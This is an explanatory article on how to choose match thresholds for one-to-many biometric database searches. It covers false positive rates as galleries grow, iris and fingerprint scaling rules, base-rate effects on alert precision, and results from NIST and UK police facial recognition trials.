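# Setting decision thresholds when a classifier searches large databases for rare targets

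## What does a one-to-many search do, and what does its threshold decide?

One-to-many search, also called identification, compares one biometric sample from an unknown person with every record in a database. A biometric sample is a measurement of the body, such as a face photograph, a fingerprint or a DNA profile. Police use these searches to identify people in security-camera images, and passport offices use them to find applicants who already hold a passport under another name. The program that compares the samples is a classifier, which sorts pairs of samples into "same person" and "different people". It gives each pair a score and checks it against a threshold, a cut-off that somebody has to choose. If the threshold is too low, the search reports strangers, and if it is too high, the search misses the person it was meant to find. Choosing a threshold gets harder as the database grows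 and the targets become rarer. False matches from such searches have led police to arrest innocent people. Most of the current evidence comes from face recognition, so the example here is a face.

### From a photograph to a candidate list

The photograph of the unknown person is the probe. The database is the gallery, which holds N records. Software finds and aligns the face in the probe, and a neural network then turns it into a template, a string of numbers that encodes the face's features. The *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), a public trial of 203 algorithms by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recorded templates from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes. Each developer keeps its format secret.

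The gallery already holds a template for every record. In the simplest design, the software compares the probe's template with all N of them, gives each pair a similarity score, and sorts the records by score. Faster designs use an index to skip many of the comparisons. NIST gives the example of a probe photo that scores 3.142 against Pat, 2.998 against Bob, 1.602 against Ben and 0.707 against Zeke. Two settings limit which of these records appear in the candidate list shown to the user. The maximum length, R, keeps only the best R records, and the threshold, T, keeps only records that score above it. With T at 2.5, the user sees Pat and Bob. With T at 3.0, the user sees only Pat. With T at 3.5, the list is empty, even if the photo is of Pat.

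Scores from different algorithms have no common unit. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides by the head of NIST's face tests, gives several algorithms' scores for two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from Idemia returned 6803.72 and one from Paravision returned 0.4118, and both scores were strong matches. An older algorithm from NEC returned 0.562, which is higher than Paravision's score, but failed to match the pictures.

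Scores from different algorithms can be compared by their false match rate (FMR), the share of single comparisons between two different people that score above a given value. Fewer than one in two million such comparisons would reach Paravision's 0.4118, whereas about one in 500 would reach NEC's 0.562. A threshold therefore can't be interpreted until someone has measured its error rates for that algorithm. A low score is also weak evidence that two pictures show different people, since a poor picture of the right person scores low too.

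Unlocking a phone by face uses the same technology for one-to-one verification. The phone compares the person in front of it only with the owner's enrolled face. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone's phone at less than one in 1,000,000, and the phone requires a passcode after five failed attempts. A false match can happen only if a stranger tries to unlock the phone and the software mistakes their face for the owner's. A search compares the probe with everyone in the gallery, so at a fixed threshold false matches become more likely as N grows.

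### Two kinds of search and their error rates

A search is mated if the person in the probe has a record in the gallery, and non-mated if not. Real systems get both kinds, usually without anyone knowing in advance which is which. The right outcome differs: a mated search should return the person's record, preferably in first place, and a non-mated search should return nothing. Each kind can go wrong in its own way, and Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, define a rate for each:

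- The false positive identification rate, FPIR(N, T), is the number of non-mated searches that return at least one record at or above the threshold, divided by the number of non-mated searches.
- The miss rate, FNIR(N, R, T), is the number of mated searches in which the right record scores below the threshold or ranks outside the top R, divided by the number of mated searches.

Many police and government documents instead quote the true positive identification rate (TPIR), which is one minus the miss rate. Grother and colleagues prefer the miss rate because readers stop noticing differences between percentages in the high nineties. For example, a fall in TPIR from 98.5% to 97% looks small but doubles the miss rate.

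FPIR counts a search as one error whether it returns one wrong person or ten. If the software cannot extract a template from a poor probe image, the failure counts as a miss in a mated search and as a correct empty result in a non-mated one. Rejecting many poor images therefore raises an algorithm's miss rate and lowers its FPIR.

A test needs both mated and non-mated searches, because the miss rate is calculated from the first kind and the false positive rate from the second. Many academic benchmarks have run only mated searches and reported how often the right person came first. Grother and colleagues call this bad practice. A developer who can assume that the right person is always in the gallery can tune the software to give its best guess every time, and a correct first place counts the same whether the match is weak or strong. Their own trials used 154,549 mated searches and 331,254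 non-mated searches, the latter with photographs of people they had kept out of the gallery. The same definitions apply to other biometrics. According to Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to n fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations*, NIST scores fingerprint searches by the miss rate at a fixed FPIR and by the miss rate at first rank.

### Three uses, three settings

NIST separates three uses of the same software, which differ in what the person searched is taken to be claiming.

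| | Positive identification | Watchlist (negative identification) | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Entry to a gym or a cruise ship | Spotting a deported person or a duplicate driving-licence application | A crime-scene photo, or a detainee without papers |
| Implied claim | "I am enrolled" | "I am not enrolled" | None |
| Threshold | High, for security | High, to limit false positives | Zero |
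| Length of the list | Usually one record | Usually empty | As many records as the operator requests |
| Human role | Rare: sorts out people the system rejects | Rare: checks each alert | Always: reviews the candidates and refers possible hits to an examiner |

A false positive at the gym door lets an outsider in. On a watchlist, it stops a passer-by or delays an honest application, and staff have to spend time reviewing it. Grother and colleagues give the example of a passport office that receives 10,000 applications a day and whose staff can review ten cases an hour. Such an office might aim for a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.024, which would produce about 240 false alerts a day, or 24 hours of review work.

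An investigation can do without a threshold because a person looks at every result. Without one, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 100% no matter how good the algorithm is, because the software sorts all N scores and returns the highest, even if they are low. If the operator asks for 50 candidates and the person in the probe has never been enrolled, the search returns 50 strangers. The top candidate is the record in the gallery most similar to the probe, but its rank doesn't show whether it is similar enough to be the same person.

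### What moving the threshold costs

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measures the trade-off between misses and false positives. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, which British police use to search the Police National Database, for the Home Office, the UK interior ministry. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the database holds about 19 million images taken of people in custody, and forces run around 25,000 searches a month. Police treat the results as intelligence, not evidence, and a trained operator and then an investigating officer check them by eye.

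The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, drawn from acting and extras agencies and from the police cadets, so that it would know the right answer to every search. The photographs were custody-style portraits, smartphone pictures like those an officer might take in the street, ordinary digital photographs, and selfies. One custody-style portrait of each volunteer went into a gallery with about 180,000 real custody images from London's Metropolitan Police. The volunteers' remaining photographs gave 3,513 mated searches. For the 3,914 non-mated searches, the laboratory removed the volunteer's own record from the gallery and searched again, so anything the software returned was a false positive.

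With no threshold the software was close to perfect at ranking. In 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches the right person came first, in two the right person came second, and in the last the software could not process the photograph. The laboratory then applied five thresholds:

| Threshold | Right person returned (TPIR) | Right person missed (miss rate) | Non-mated searches returning someone (FPIR) |
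|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 32.6% |

The threshold causes almost all the misses in this table. At 0.90, the software missed 8.1% of the volunteers who were in the gallery. It had ranked nearly all of these missed volunteers first, but their scores were too low to report.

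The trade-off also changes as the threshold falls. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.85 finds another 5.5 people per 100 mated searches and adds false positives in 0.2 of every 100 non-mated searches. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 finds only another 0.3 people per 100 mated searches and adds false positives in 19.5 of every 100 non-mated searches. On these figures, 0.70 is hard to justify unless a miss is far worse than a false match or someone has time to review every list carefully. Thresholds between 0.90 and 0.80 are all reasonable, and the table alone isn't enough to choose among them, because the best choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how many of the searches are mated.

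The figures apply only to this test. Finding no false positives in 3,914 searches is a good result, but it does not show that the true rate is zero. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, whereas police probes often come from security cameras, doorbells and dashcams. The laboratory warns that a threshold may need adjusting for image quality. The real database is about a hundred times larger than the test gallery, which raises FPIR. The percentages are averages, and at some thresholds error rates differed considerably by sex, ethnicity and age.

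The same pattern appears in much larger galleries. In NIST's 2019 results, the algorithm Yitu-5 searched a gallery of 12 million people and failed to put the right person first in 0.55% of mated searches. When NIST set the threshold so that at most one non-mated search in a thousand returned anyone, its miss rate rose to 11.1%. By 2021 the two best algorithms missed between 3% and 5% at the same limit, still many times the miss rate of a search with no threshold.

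### Two ways for a target to be rare

How much a given FPIR matters depends on how many searches are non-mated. The prior is the probability, before a search is run, that the search is mated, and it can be low for two different reasons.

Most watchlist searches are non-mated because few of the people who pass the camera are on the list. Western Australia's police ran a five-month trial of live face recognition in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), which relays a Guardian story, gives the police count as 1,380,882 faces scanned, 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) puts the total number of alerts at 292, or about one for every 4,700 faces. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts. Nobody knows how many listed people walked past undetected, but even if the cameras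 missed as many as they caught, only about one face in 2,400 across the trial belonged to someone on the list. The system was therefore useful only if its threshold was high enough for almost every search to return no candidates.

A criminal investigation may have only one probe, and investigators may not know whether the culprit is in the gallery. Grother and colleagues note that the prior probability of the culprit being there may be high if, for example, a hotel-room theft looks like an inside job. But a gallery of custody images contains only people the police have already detained, so it has no record of a first offender. Grother's 2026 slides list five conditions under which a face search will succeed every time. Most concern the age of the software and the state of the pictures, which an investigator can check. Another is that the right person is in the database, which is often what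 the investigator is trying to find out.

Non-mated searches give reviewers more work than mated ones, and Grother and colleagues give a formula for the workload. For example, an algorithm might return 50 candidates and always rank the right person first, with the culprit in the gallery in half of all searches. In a mated search, the reviewer looks at one face, recognises it and stops. In a non-mated search, the reviewer looks at all 50 and should reject every one. The average is 25.5 faces per search, and almost all of them come from non-mated searches. Both kinds of search return lists with the same length and layout, so without a threshold the reviewer can tell them apart only by the scores, the faces and any other evidence.

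## How do false positives grow as the gallery grows?

At a fixed threshold, false positives grow with the gallery. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives a simple model that predicts how fast they grow for algorithms that compare the probe with every record separately, as most do.

### The binomial formula

At threshold T, a comparison between two different people scores above the threshold with probability FMR and below it with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, all N of them score below it with probability (1 − FMR)^N. A non-mated search returns nobody only when that happens, so:

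FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When N × FMR is far below 1, the terms in FMR² and higher powers are too small to matter, and the formula reduces to a product:

FPIR ≈ N × FMR

N × FMR is also the average number of strangers that a non-mated search returns. This average can exceed 1, but FPIR is a probability and cannot, so the approximation FPIR ≈ N × FMR becomes inaccurate as the average approaches 1. The table uses an FMR of one in a million, the rate Apple quotes for Face ID.

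| Gallery size N | Average strangers returned per search | FPIR | FMR needed to hold FPIR at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 1 in 10 million |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 1 in 1 billion |
| 12 million | 12 | 99.999% | 1 in 12 billion |

A false match rate (FMR) of one in a million is good enough for a phone but too high for a national database. With 12 million records, a search for someone who isn't in the database returns a dozen false matches on average, and almost every such search returns at least one. Holding the false positive identification rate (FPIR) at 0.1% would need an FMR of about 8 in 100 billion.

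Few tests are large enough to measure a rate that low. NIST's 2018 trial was, because it ran 331,254 non-mated searches against a gallery of 26.1 million photographs, for a total of 8.6 trillion comparisons. With the threshold set so that one non-mated search in 400 returned somebody, the trial produced 828 false positives, an FMR of about one in 10 billion.

False matches accumulate faster still when an agency compares everyone in a gallery with everyone else to find people who have enrolled twice. N people make N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the gallery size. In *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, Daugman calculates how many people a gallery must hold before at least one false match is more likely than not. The answer is 38 people at an FMR of one in a thousand, 1,177 at one in a million, and about 1.2 million at one in a trillion.

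### How far the threshold must rise

The FMR has to fall by the same factor that N grows, but the threshold may need to rise only a little, because scores between strangers quickly become rarer as the score increases. The rate of this decline depends on the upper tail of the non-mated score distribution, the part above a high value.

Suppose the tail is exponential. The share of non-mated scores above T is then C × e^(−T/β), where C is a constant and β is the rise in score that cuts the share by a factor of e, about 2.7. Setting N times this share equal to a target FPIR, written F, and solving for T gives:

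T = β ln N + β ln(C/F)

With a fixed target F, only the first term changes as the gallery grows, so the threshold rises with the logarithm of N. Doubling the gallery adds 0.69β to the threshold, and multiplying it by ten adds 2.3β. Going from 1,000 records to 12 million adds only 9.4β. Cutting F to a tenth also adds 2.3β.

The exponential tail is an assumption that needs checking for each algorithm. The threshold can rise more slowly than the logarithm of the gallery size if the tail thins out faster than an exponential, as a normal curve's does, but it must rise faster if the tail thins out more slowly.

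The score between two pictures of the same person normally doesn't depend on the size of the gallery, so even a small rise in the threshold can turn correct matches into misses. The rise adds almost no misses if nearly all same-person pairs score far above any pair of strangers, but it adds many if a lot of same-person scores are just above the old threshold.

### Daugman's rule for iris searches

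John Daugman, who invented iris recognition, published a rule for tightening the criterion as the database grows. His software turns the texture of the iris, the coloured ring of the eye, into a code of 2,048 bits and compares two codes by their Hamming distance, the fraction of bits that differ. A smaller distance means a closer match, so tightening the criterion means lowering the maximum distance accepted as a match.

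Iris codes from different eyes disagree on about half their bits, as two series of coin tosses would. The bits within a code are correlated, so comparing two codes amounts to about 245 independent tosses. That is still enough to make it extremely rare for codes from different eyes to disagree on far fewer than half their bits. *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* (Daugman, 2005) compared every pair among 632,500 irises from a border watchlist in the United Arab Emirates and tabulated the false match rate at each threshold.

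To apply the rule from Daugman's *Probing the Uniqueness and Randomness of IrisCodes*, an operator multiplies the size of the database by the number of searches planned over some period, then looks up the criterion that keeps the risk of a false match over that many comparisons acceptably low. The last row below is Daugman's example, and the other rows apply his rule to his table.

| Task | Comparisons | Criterion | False match rate at that criterion | Expected false matches |
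|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search of 1,000 irises | 1,000 | 0.317 | 1 in 1 million | 0.001 |
| One search of 12 million irises | 12 million | 0.272 | 1 in 13 billion | 0.0009 |
| 10,000 searches a day of 12 million irises, for 1,000 days | 120 trillion | 0.230 | 1 in 300 trillion | 0.4 |
| Every UK resident against every other | 1,800 trillion | 0.220 | 1 in 5,000 trillion | 0.4 |

Between the first two rows, the gallery grows 12,000-fold, but the share of bits allowed to disagree falls only from 31.7% to 27.2%. Daugman (2012) reports in *Iris Recognition* that each cut of 0.01 in the criterion generally lowers the false match rate about tenfold. The criterion therefore follows the logarithmic rule, falling by a fixed step for each tenfold growth in the gallery.

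The rates in the last two rows are extrapolations. Daugman observed no matches below a distance of about 0.26 and calculated the smaller rates from the binomial curve that fitted the rest of his data. NIST later made 1.2 trillion comparisons between 315,000 iris images and 3.9 million from a second population, and its measurements support the curve over the range they covered. At a criterion of 0.31, Daugman had predicted one false match in 137 million comparisons and NIST measured one in 165 million. At 0.28, he had predicted one in 92 billion and NIST measured one in 40 billion, about twice the predicted rate. That error is small for a rate this low, and lowering the criterion by less than 0.01 would make up for it.

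The web page *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* describes iris software that applies a version of the rule automatically, tightening its criterion as N grows. The title is true only because of that adjustment. At a fixed criterion, false matches accumulate in iris searches as in any other.

Tightening the threshold adds few misses for Daugman's algorithm because codes from the same eye usually differ in far fewer bits than codes from different eyes. He reports that its false match rate can fall by a factor of 10,000 or more while the rate of missed matches less than doubles. Misses can rise more sharply in other iris searches. NIST (2026) tested one algorithm on a gallery of 500,000 people at FPIRs of 1% and 0.1%. At the lower FPIR, its miss rate rose from 0.51% to 0.61% with both eyes and from 1.2% to 11.3% with one eye. An operator therefore needs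 a table for the algorithm and kind of probe in use.

### Twins, duplicates and other failures of the formula

The binomial formula treats every probe as equally likely to match a stranger. Daugman and Cathryn Downing tested this for irises in *Searching for doppelgängers*, comparing each of about 250,000 irises with thousands of others and calculating a separate false match rate for each one. About 12% had a rate more than twice the overall rate, and 0.57% had a rate more than five times the overall rate. They judged the differences too small to matter except for a very few people. For faces the differences are larger, and false match rates also vary between demographic groups.

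Differences in FMR between probes matter most when N × FMR is near 1. Suppose the average FMR is one in a million, but half of all probes have a rate of two in a million and the other half never match a stranger. With a million records, the formula gives an FPIR of 63%, but the true figure is 43%. Searches still return one false match on average, but these are concentrated in half of the searches, and FPIR counts a search only once however many false matches it returns. When N × FMR is small, the differences between probes have almost no effect on FPIR.

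Twins are a harder problem because their faces are alike, and raising the threshold doesn't change that. NIST added photographs of one twin from each pair to a gallery of 640,000 mugshots and searched for both twins. Searches for the absent twin often matched the sibling's record, even at a threshold that only one in a thousand non-mated searches would normally exceed. Most of the twins the software correctly rejected were fraternal twins of different sexes. In an investigative search, a twin would typically appear at rank one, or at rank two if the right person was also in the gallery.

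By a rough calculation, identical twins could account for a quarter of the false positives allowed at an FPIR of 0.1%, before counting fraternal twins, other siblings or chance look-alikes. According to Grother, 0.7% of Americans are identical twins. If a gallery holds 12 million people drawn at random from a population of about 340 million, any given person has about a 3.5% chance of being in it. About one non-mated search in 4,000 would then involve someone whose identical twin is in the gallery. Real mugshot galleries are not random samples, and twins who grow up together may be more likely than strangers to both have a record.

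Duplicate identities cause a similar problem. If a person has been enrolled under two names, a search for one can correctly find the other, and the test will count it as a false match. Daugman points out that with one such person among N test subjects, the test cannot measure a false match rate below about 2/N². With 10,000 subjects, that limit is one in 50 million, however good the algorithm is. NIST avoided the problem in its iris trial by comparing two populations so different in geography and occupation that nobody was likely to belong to both.

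N × FMR still gives the average number of reported records per search when the gallery contains twins and duplicates, provided the FMR is averaged over all pairs, including those. However, the logarithmic rule for the threshold fails, because raising T removes chance look-alikes at an exponential rate but removes very few twins, and almost no duplicates until it also starts to remove correct matches. An FMR from a small sample, in which twins and duplicates hardly ever occur, will therefore give too low an FPIR for a national gallery.

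### Algorithms whose FPIR does not grow

The formula does not hold for some algorithms because of how they are designed. NIST found that a significant minority do not treat a search as N separate comparisons. Some of these stabilise the upper tail of the non-mated scores, so that FPIR stays constant as N grows. NIST contrasts an algorithm from SenseTime, whose FPIR grows in proportion to N, with one from NEC, whose FPIR does not.

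Developers keep their methods secret, but one way to get this result is to adjust each score based on how the rest of the gallery scored against the same probe. If the gallery contains many people who resemble the probe, the software lowers every candidate's score. A larger gallery contains more such people, so the reduction grows with N.

A stable FPIR lets an operator keep the same threshold as the database grows, and it also narrows the differences in FPIR between demographic groups. But the score adjustment that keeps FPIR stable also lowers the correct match's score, so some mated searches will become misses, much as they would if the threshold were raised. The adjustment can still be worthwhile, because it lowers scores most for the probes that attract the most look-alikes, whereas a higher threshold applies equally to every probe.

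The operator also can no longer predict the FPIR from the false match rate in one-to-one tests, because the same two photographs can get different scores in different galleries. NIST concludes that running one-to-many trials is the only way to find out how such an algorithm behaves.

Measurements from iris recognition show the tradeoff in adjusting scores, although the adjustment there is for the amount of visible iris, not the size of the gallery. In *New Methods in Iris Recognition*, Daugman (2007) found that, without adjustment, a false match at one strict criterion was 1,000 times more likely when the software compared 400 bits than when it compared 1,000. The adjustment requires closer agreement when eyelids or eyelashes hide part of the iris. It roughly doubled the rate of wrongly rejected matches on a small set of difficult images, but cut false matches about 2,000-fold at the strictest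 setting over 200 billion comparisons. It is close to necessary for a national database, but for a small one the extra wrong rejections outweigh the benefit.

### What happened with 12 million people in 2018

NIST's 2018 trial tested how a large gallery affects both kinds of face search. The algorithms were from that year, and absolute error rates have fallen since.

Ranking accuracy fell only slightly as the gallery grew. The most accurate algorithm, NEC-2, failed to put the right person first in 0.26% of mated searches with 640,000 people in the gallery, and in 0.31% with 12 million. The miss rate therefore rose by about a fifth while the gallery grew almost 19-fold. NIST describes this growth as a power law in gallery size, with an exponent of about 0.06 for some of the more accurate algorithms. At that exponent, a gallery ten times larger produces about 15% more misses. A larger gallery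 contains more look-alikes, but most of them still score lower than the right person.

Miss rates were much higher with a threshold. NIST set the threshold so that only one in a thousand searches for people not in the gallery returned anyone. The best algorithm, NEC-3, then missed 5.8% of the people who were in the gallery with one recent photograph of each person on file, and 7.9% with every available photograph on file. Seven of the nine leading algorithms that NIST plotted for the larger gallery missed more than 10%.

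The miss rate of NEC's software stayed fairly flat as NIST raised the threshold, until only about one non-mated search in 400 returned anyone, and then rose steeply. The false positives that remained at that point were largely twins, close look-alikes and people with two identities, and they scored as high as many genuine matches. The genuine matches that scored low mostly involved old or poor photographs. No threshold can separate these matches from the false positives, so an operator who wants a very low FPIR from such software has to accept many misses.

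Bad test images caused some of the 2018 misses. When NIST (2021) removed images that should not have been included, such as side views, tattoos of faces and faces printed on T-shirts, every algorithm's miss rate fell. The 2018 figures are therefore somewhat too pessimistic about frontal portraits, although a real police database contains bad images too.

### Faces and fingerprints in 2026

Face algorithms have improved a great deal since 2018. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for NEC at a fixed FPIR. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 5.8% of 2018, because NIST tests several galleries and image types and the results differ widely between them. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) took first place in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including the one with 12 million people, and in its test of visa photographs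 against border photographs. An operator choosing a threshold needs an algorithm's miss rate at a stated FPIR and gallery size, which a ranking doesn't provide.

Grother's slides from June 2026 describe a search for a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people. He ran ten algorithms, using other pictures of himself as probes. They ranked the portrait first, with a high score, for probes that included a full profile from 2014 and a face tilted by 55 degrees. A few pictures were harder to match. One didn't return the portrait among the first 50 candidates, and for another only one algorithm found it, at rank 15. A third returned the portrait first but with a weak score, so a search with a high threshold would have missed it.

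This example uses one man's photo album, but Grother's slides also cover a full trial with 12 million mugshots. In that trial, high scores between different people still overlap with scores between pictures of the same person, which Grother attributes to twins, siblings and people who appear in the data under two identities. Better algorithms move most same-person scores further from those of unrelated strangers, but they do much less to tell identical twins apart.

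Fingerprint searches are more accurate when they use all ten fingers. NIST relaunched its one-to-many fingerprint evaluation in September 2025 after a 13-year gap, and one of its three tests uses only index fingers, with 1.6 million images. When NIST held the false positive identification rate (FPIR) to 0.1% or lower in that test, Tech5's algorithm missed 0.1% of searches for people who were in the database. With no threshold, it failed to rank the correct match first in 0.04% of those searches. IDEMIA's algorithm later missed 0.03% at the same FPIR limit, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale*.

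Another test uses identification flats, prints made by pressing down the four fingers of each hand and then both thumbs. Biometric Update's *Identy joins NIST fingerprint biometrics performance evaluation with strong results* reports that Identy's algorithm missed 0.01% of mated searches at an FPIR of 0.1%. By May 2026, Dermalog was one of two participants with no misses at the same FPIR, according to Biometric Update's *ROC tops NIST fingerprint identification benchmark*.

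The galleries and images differ from those in the face trials, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But the gap from the 2018 face results is too wide for that alone to explain it. Even then, NIST noted that the steep rise in misses at low FPIR did not occur in ten-finger searches.

Ten fingers give a search several pieces of partly independent evidence. Daugman makes the same point about eyes, noting that if each eye alone has a false match rate of one in a billion and the two are independent, the rate for a match on both is one in a billion billion. Fingerprints and irises also differ between identical twins. A face search usually has one photograph, and a second photograph of the same face adds much less than a second finger or eye, because a person who resembles the target in one picture will often do so in another.

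## Why can most alerts be wrong when the error rate is tiny?

FPIR is the chance that searching for someone who is not in the gallery produces an alert. An officer who receives an alert needs to know its precision, the chance that the person in front of the camera is the person on the list. Precision depends on the prior as well as on the software. If a crowd contains few listed people, the software has many opportunities to flag a stranger and few to flag the right person.

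### Precision from three numbers

Suppose an agency runs S searches and a share π of them are mated, so that π is the prior. The mated searches return the right person π × S × TPIR times, and the non-mated searches return a stranger (1 − π) × S × FPIR times. Precision is the number of correct alerts divided by the number of all alerts, and S cancels out:

Precision = (π × TPIR) / (π × TPIR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

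The formula ignores mated searches that return a stranger instead of the right person, which are rare at watchlist thresholds. Dividing correct alerts by false ones gives a version that is easier to use by hand:

Correct alerts per false alert = (π / (1 − π)) × (TPIR / FPIR)

Suppose a camera scans 100,000 passers-by, ten of whom are on the watchlist. With a TPIR of 90%, it finds nine of the ten. At an FPIR of 0.01%, it also flags about ten of the other 99,990 people, so nine alerts in 19 are correct, a precision of 47%. At an FPIR of 0.1%, it flags about 100 of them, and precision falls to 8%. In the last column of the table, the TPIR is still 90%, but half of all searches are assumed to be mated.

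| FPIR | False alerts among 100,000 passers-by | Precision if 1 search in 10,000 is mated | Precision if 1 search in 2 is mated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 47% | 99.99% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 90% | 99.999% |

Finding more of the listed people barely raises precision. If the camera caught all ten at an FPIR of 0.01%, precision would rise only from 47% to 50%. Most alerts are correct only when FPIR is well below the prior.

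Overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance here. At an FPIR of 0.01%, the camera makes 11 mistakes (ten false alerts and one miss), so it classifies 99.989% of the faces correctly. A camera that never raised an alert would make only ten mistakes and score 99.990%.

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) works through the same problem for software that looks for break-ins in computer logs. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result without considering how common the condition is. Axelsson, who credits the idea to earlier work by Matthews, illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

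Axelsson's example for computer security is a small office whose machines write a million log records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders, so the prior is two in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at that false alarm rate, the share of real alarms falls to 58%. If it catches every intrusion but its false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%. Axelsson thought that people would stop heeding the alarms long before that. He cites studies of operators in plants such as power stations and paper mills, which suggest that most stop trusting a device once half of its alarms are false.

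### When the culprit may well be in the gallery

*Police use of Facial Recognition* (Home Office, 2023) describes how British police investigating a crime compare the culprit's face with arrest photographs. Many offenders have been arrested before, so the prior probability that the culprit is in the database may be far higher than it is for a face scanned in a street. A prior of one half is an assumption that simplifies the arithmetic.

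With a prior of one half, a TPIR of 90% and an FPIR of 0.1%, two thousand searches return about 900 correct matches and one false one. In the watchlist case, scanning two thousand faces gives two false alerts and, on average, 0.18 correct ones, or one correct alert for every 11 false ones. False matches per search are only twice as common in the street, but correct matches are far rarer. The street also produces more searches. A live camera on a busy street can scan as many faces in a few hours as British forces search for on the Police National Database in a month.

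This advantage exists only if the agency applies a threshold. Without one, if half the searches are non-mated, at least half the top-ranked candidates are the wrong person. The same formula applies to a fingerprint or DNA profile found by searching a database.

The prior, meaning the share of searches that are mated, matters less as FPIR falls. At the 0.70 threshold in the National Physical Laboratory's test of the Police National Database software, where FPIR was 32.6%, precision would be 75% if half of the searches were mated but only 25% if one in ten were. At 0.85, where FPIR was 0.2%, the same change in the prior would lower precision only from 99.8% to 98.2%. An investigator who doesn't know the prior can therefore rely fairly heavily on a match at the higher threshold, provided the probe is as good as the laboratory's photographs.

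### Why the prior is seldom known

Nobody can count the people on the watchlist whom a live camera missed, so police can estimate only the product of the prior and the TPIR from their records. To separate the two, a force has to use a TPIR measured in a test with volunteers, and real crowds may behave differently. Some people look down at their phones, and a few may hide their faces.

In a criminal investigation, police learn whether the search was mated, meaning the person was in the database, only if they solve the case. They presumably solve more of the cases in which the search worked, so a prior calculated from solved cases would be too high. Real figures for computer intrusions were also hard to get, so Axelsson assumed one or two attempts a day.

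The prior also changes from place to place. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London stations in a trial that cost about £320,000 and led directly to no arrests. The system raised one alert in six months, and it was wrong, according to the Russian newspaper Российская газета's *В Лондоне провалом завершились испытания системы распознавания лиц на вокзалах* (2026), which cites a Guardian story. Fraser Sampson, a former UK biometrics commissioner who is now a director of the face recognition company Facewatch, told reporters that the result depends on the site, the time of day, who is on the watchlist and how likely those people are to be there.

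### The 2023 test of London's live system

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) provides the most useful measurement of TPIR and FPIR for a live system. It reports a National Physical Laboratory test of the NEC software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. In the summer of 2022, volunteers walked among the public past police cameras at five deployments in London and Cardiff. The volunteers were not on the police watchlists, so the test did not interrupt the operations. The laboratory later replayed the video against its own watchlists.

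To measure TPIR, the study put the volunteers' pictures on a list with about 178,000 custody images. To measure FPIR, it removed them and counted how often the software matched a volunteer to someone else. Each measurement used about 4,000 walks past a camera. Police watchlists are much shorter, so Mansfield scaled the false positive rates down in proportion, dividing by 17.8 for a list of 10,000, which is consistent with the approximation FPIR ≈ N × FMR. The last column of the table combines his figures with a prior of one in 10,000.

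| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR, watchlist of 10,000 | FPIR, watchlist of 1,000 | Precision, watchlist of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | under 0.004% | under 0.001% | above 66% |
| 0.62 | 82% | under 0.004% | under 0.001% | above 67% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.014% | 0.002% | 38% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.027% | 0.003% | 25% |
| 0.56 | 94% | 0.065% | 0.007% | 13% |

Mansfield's headline figures for a list of 10,000 people are a TPIR of 89% and an FPIR of 0.017%, or one in 6,000, at a threshold of 0.60 with looser settings for detecting faces. For a list of 1,000, the FPIR is 0.002%, or one in 60,000. The FPIR estimates rest on only 12 false positives from seven volunteers. Allowing for chance alone, the true rate for the longer list could be anywhere from about one in 3,000 to one in 11,000. The volunteers had agreed not to look down at their phones while walking towards the camera, which probably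 raised the TPIR.

A shorter watchlist makes alerts more reliable only if the police drop the people who are least likely to be nearby. Cutting a list from 10,000 people to 1,000 cuts the false alerts tenfold. But if the police choose the 1,000 at random, the number of listed people who walk past also falls tenfold, so precision stays the same.

### Fewer false alerts since 2017

Early live facial recognition systems raised mostly false alerts. According to press reports in 2018, about 92% of alerts were false when South Wales Police scanned the crowds at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff. SW Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that 87.5% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts were false in 2020 and 0.56% in 2025.

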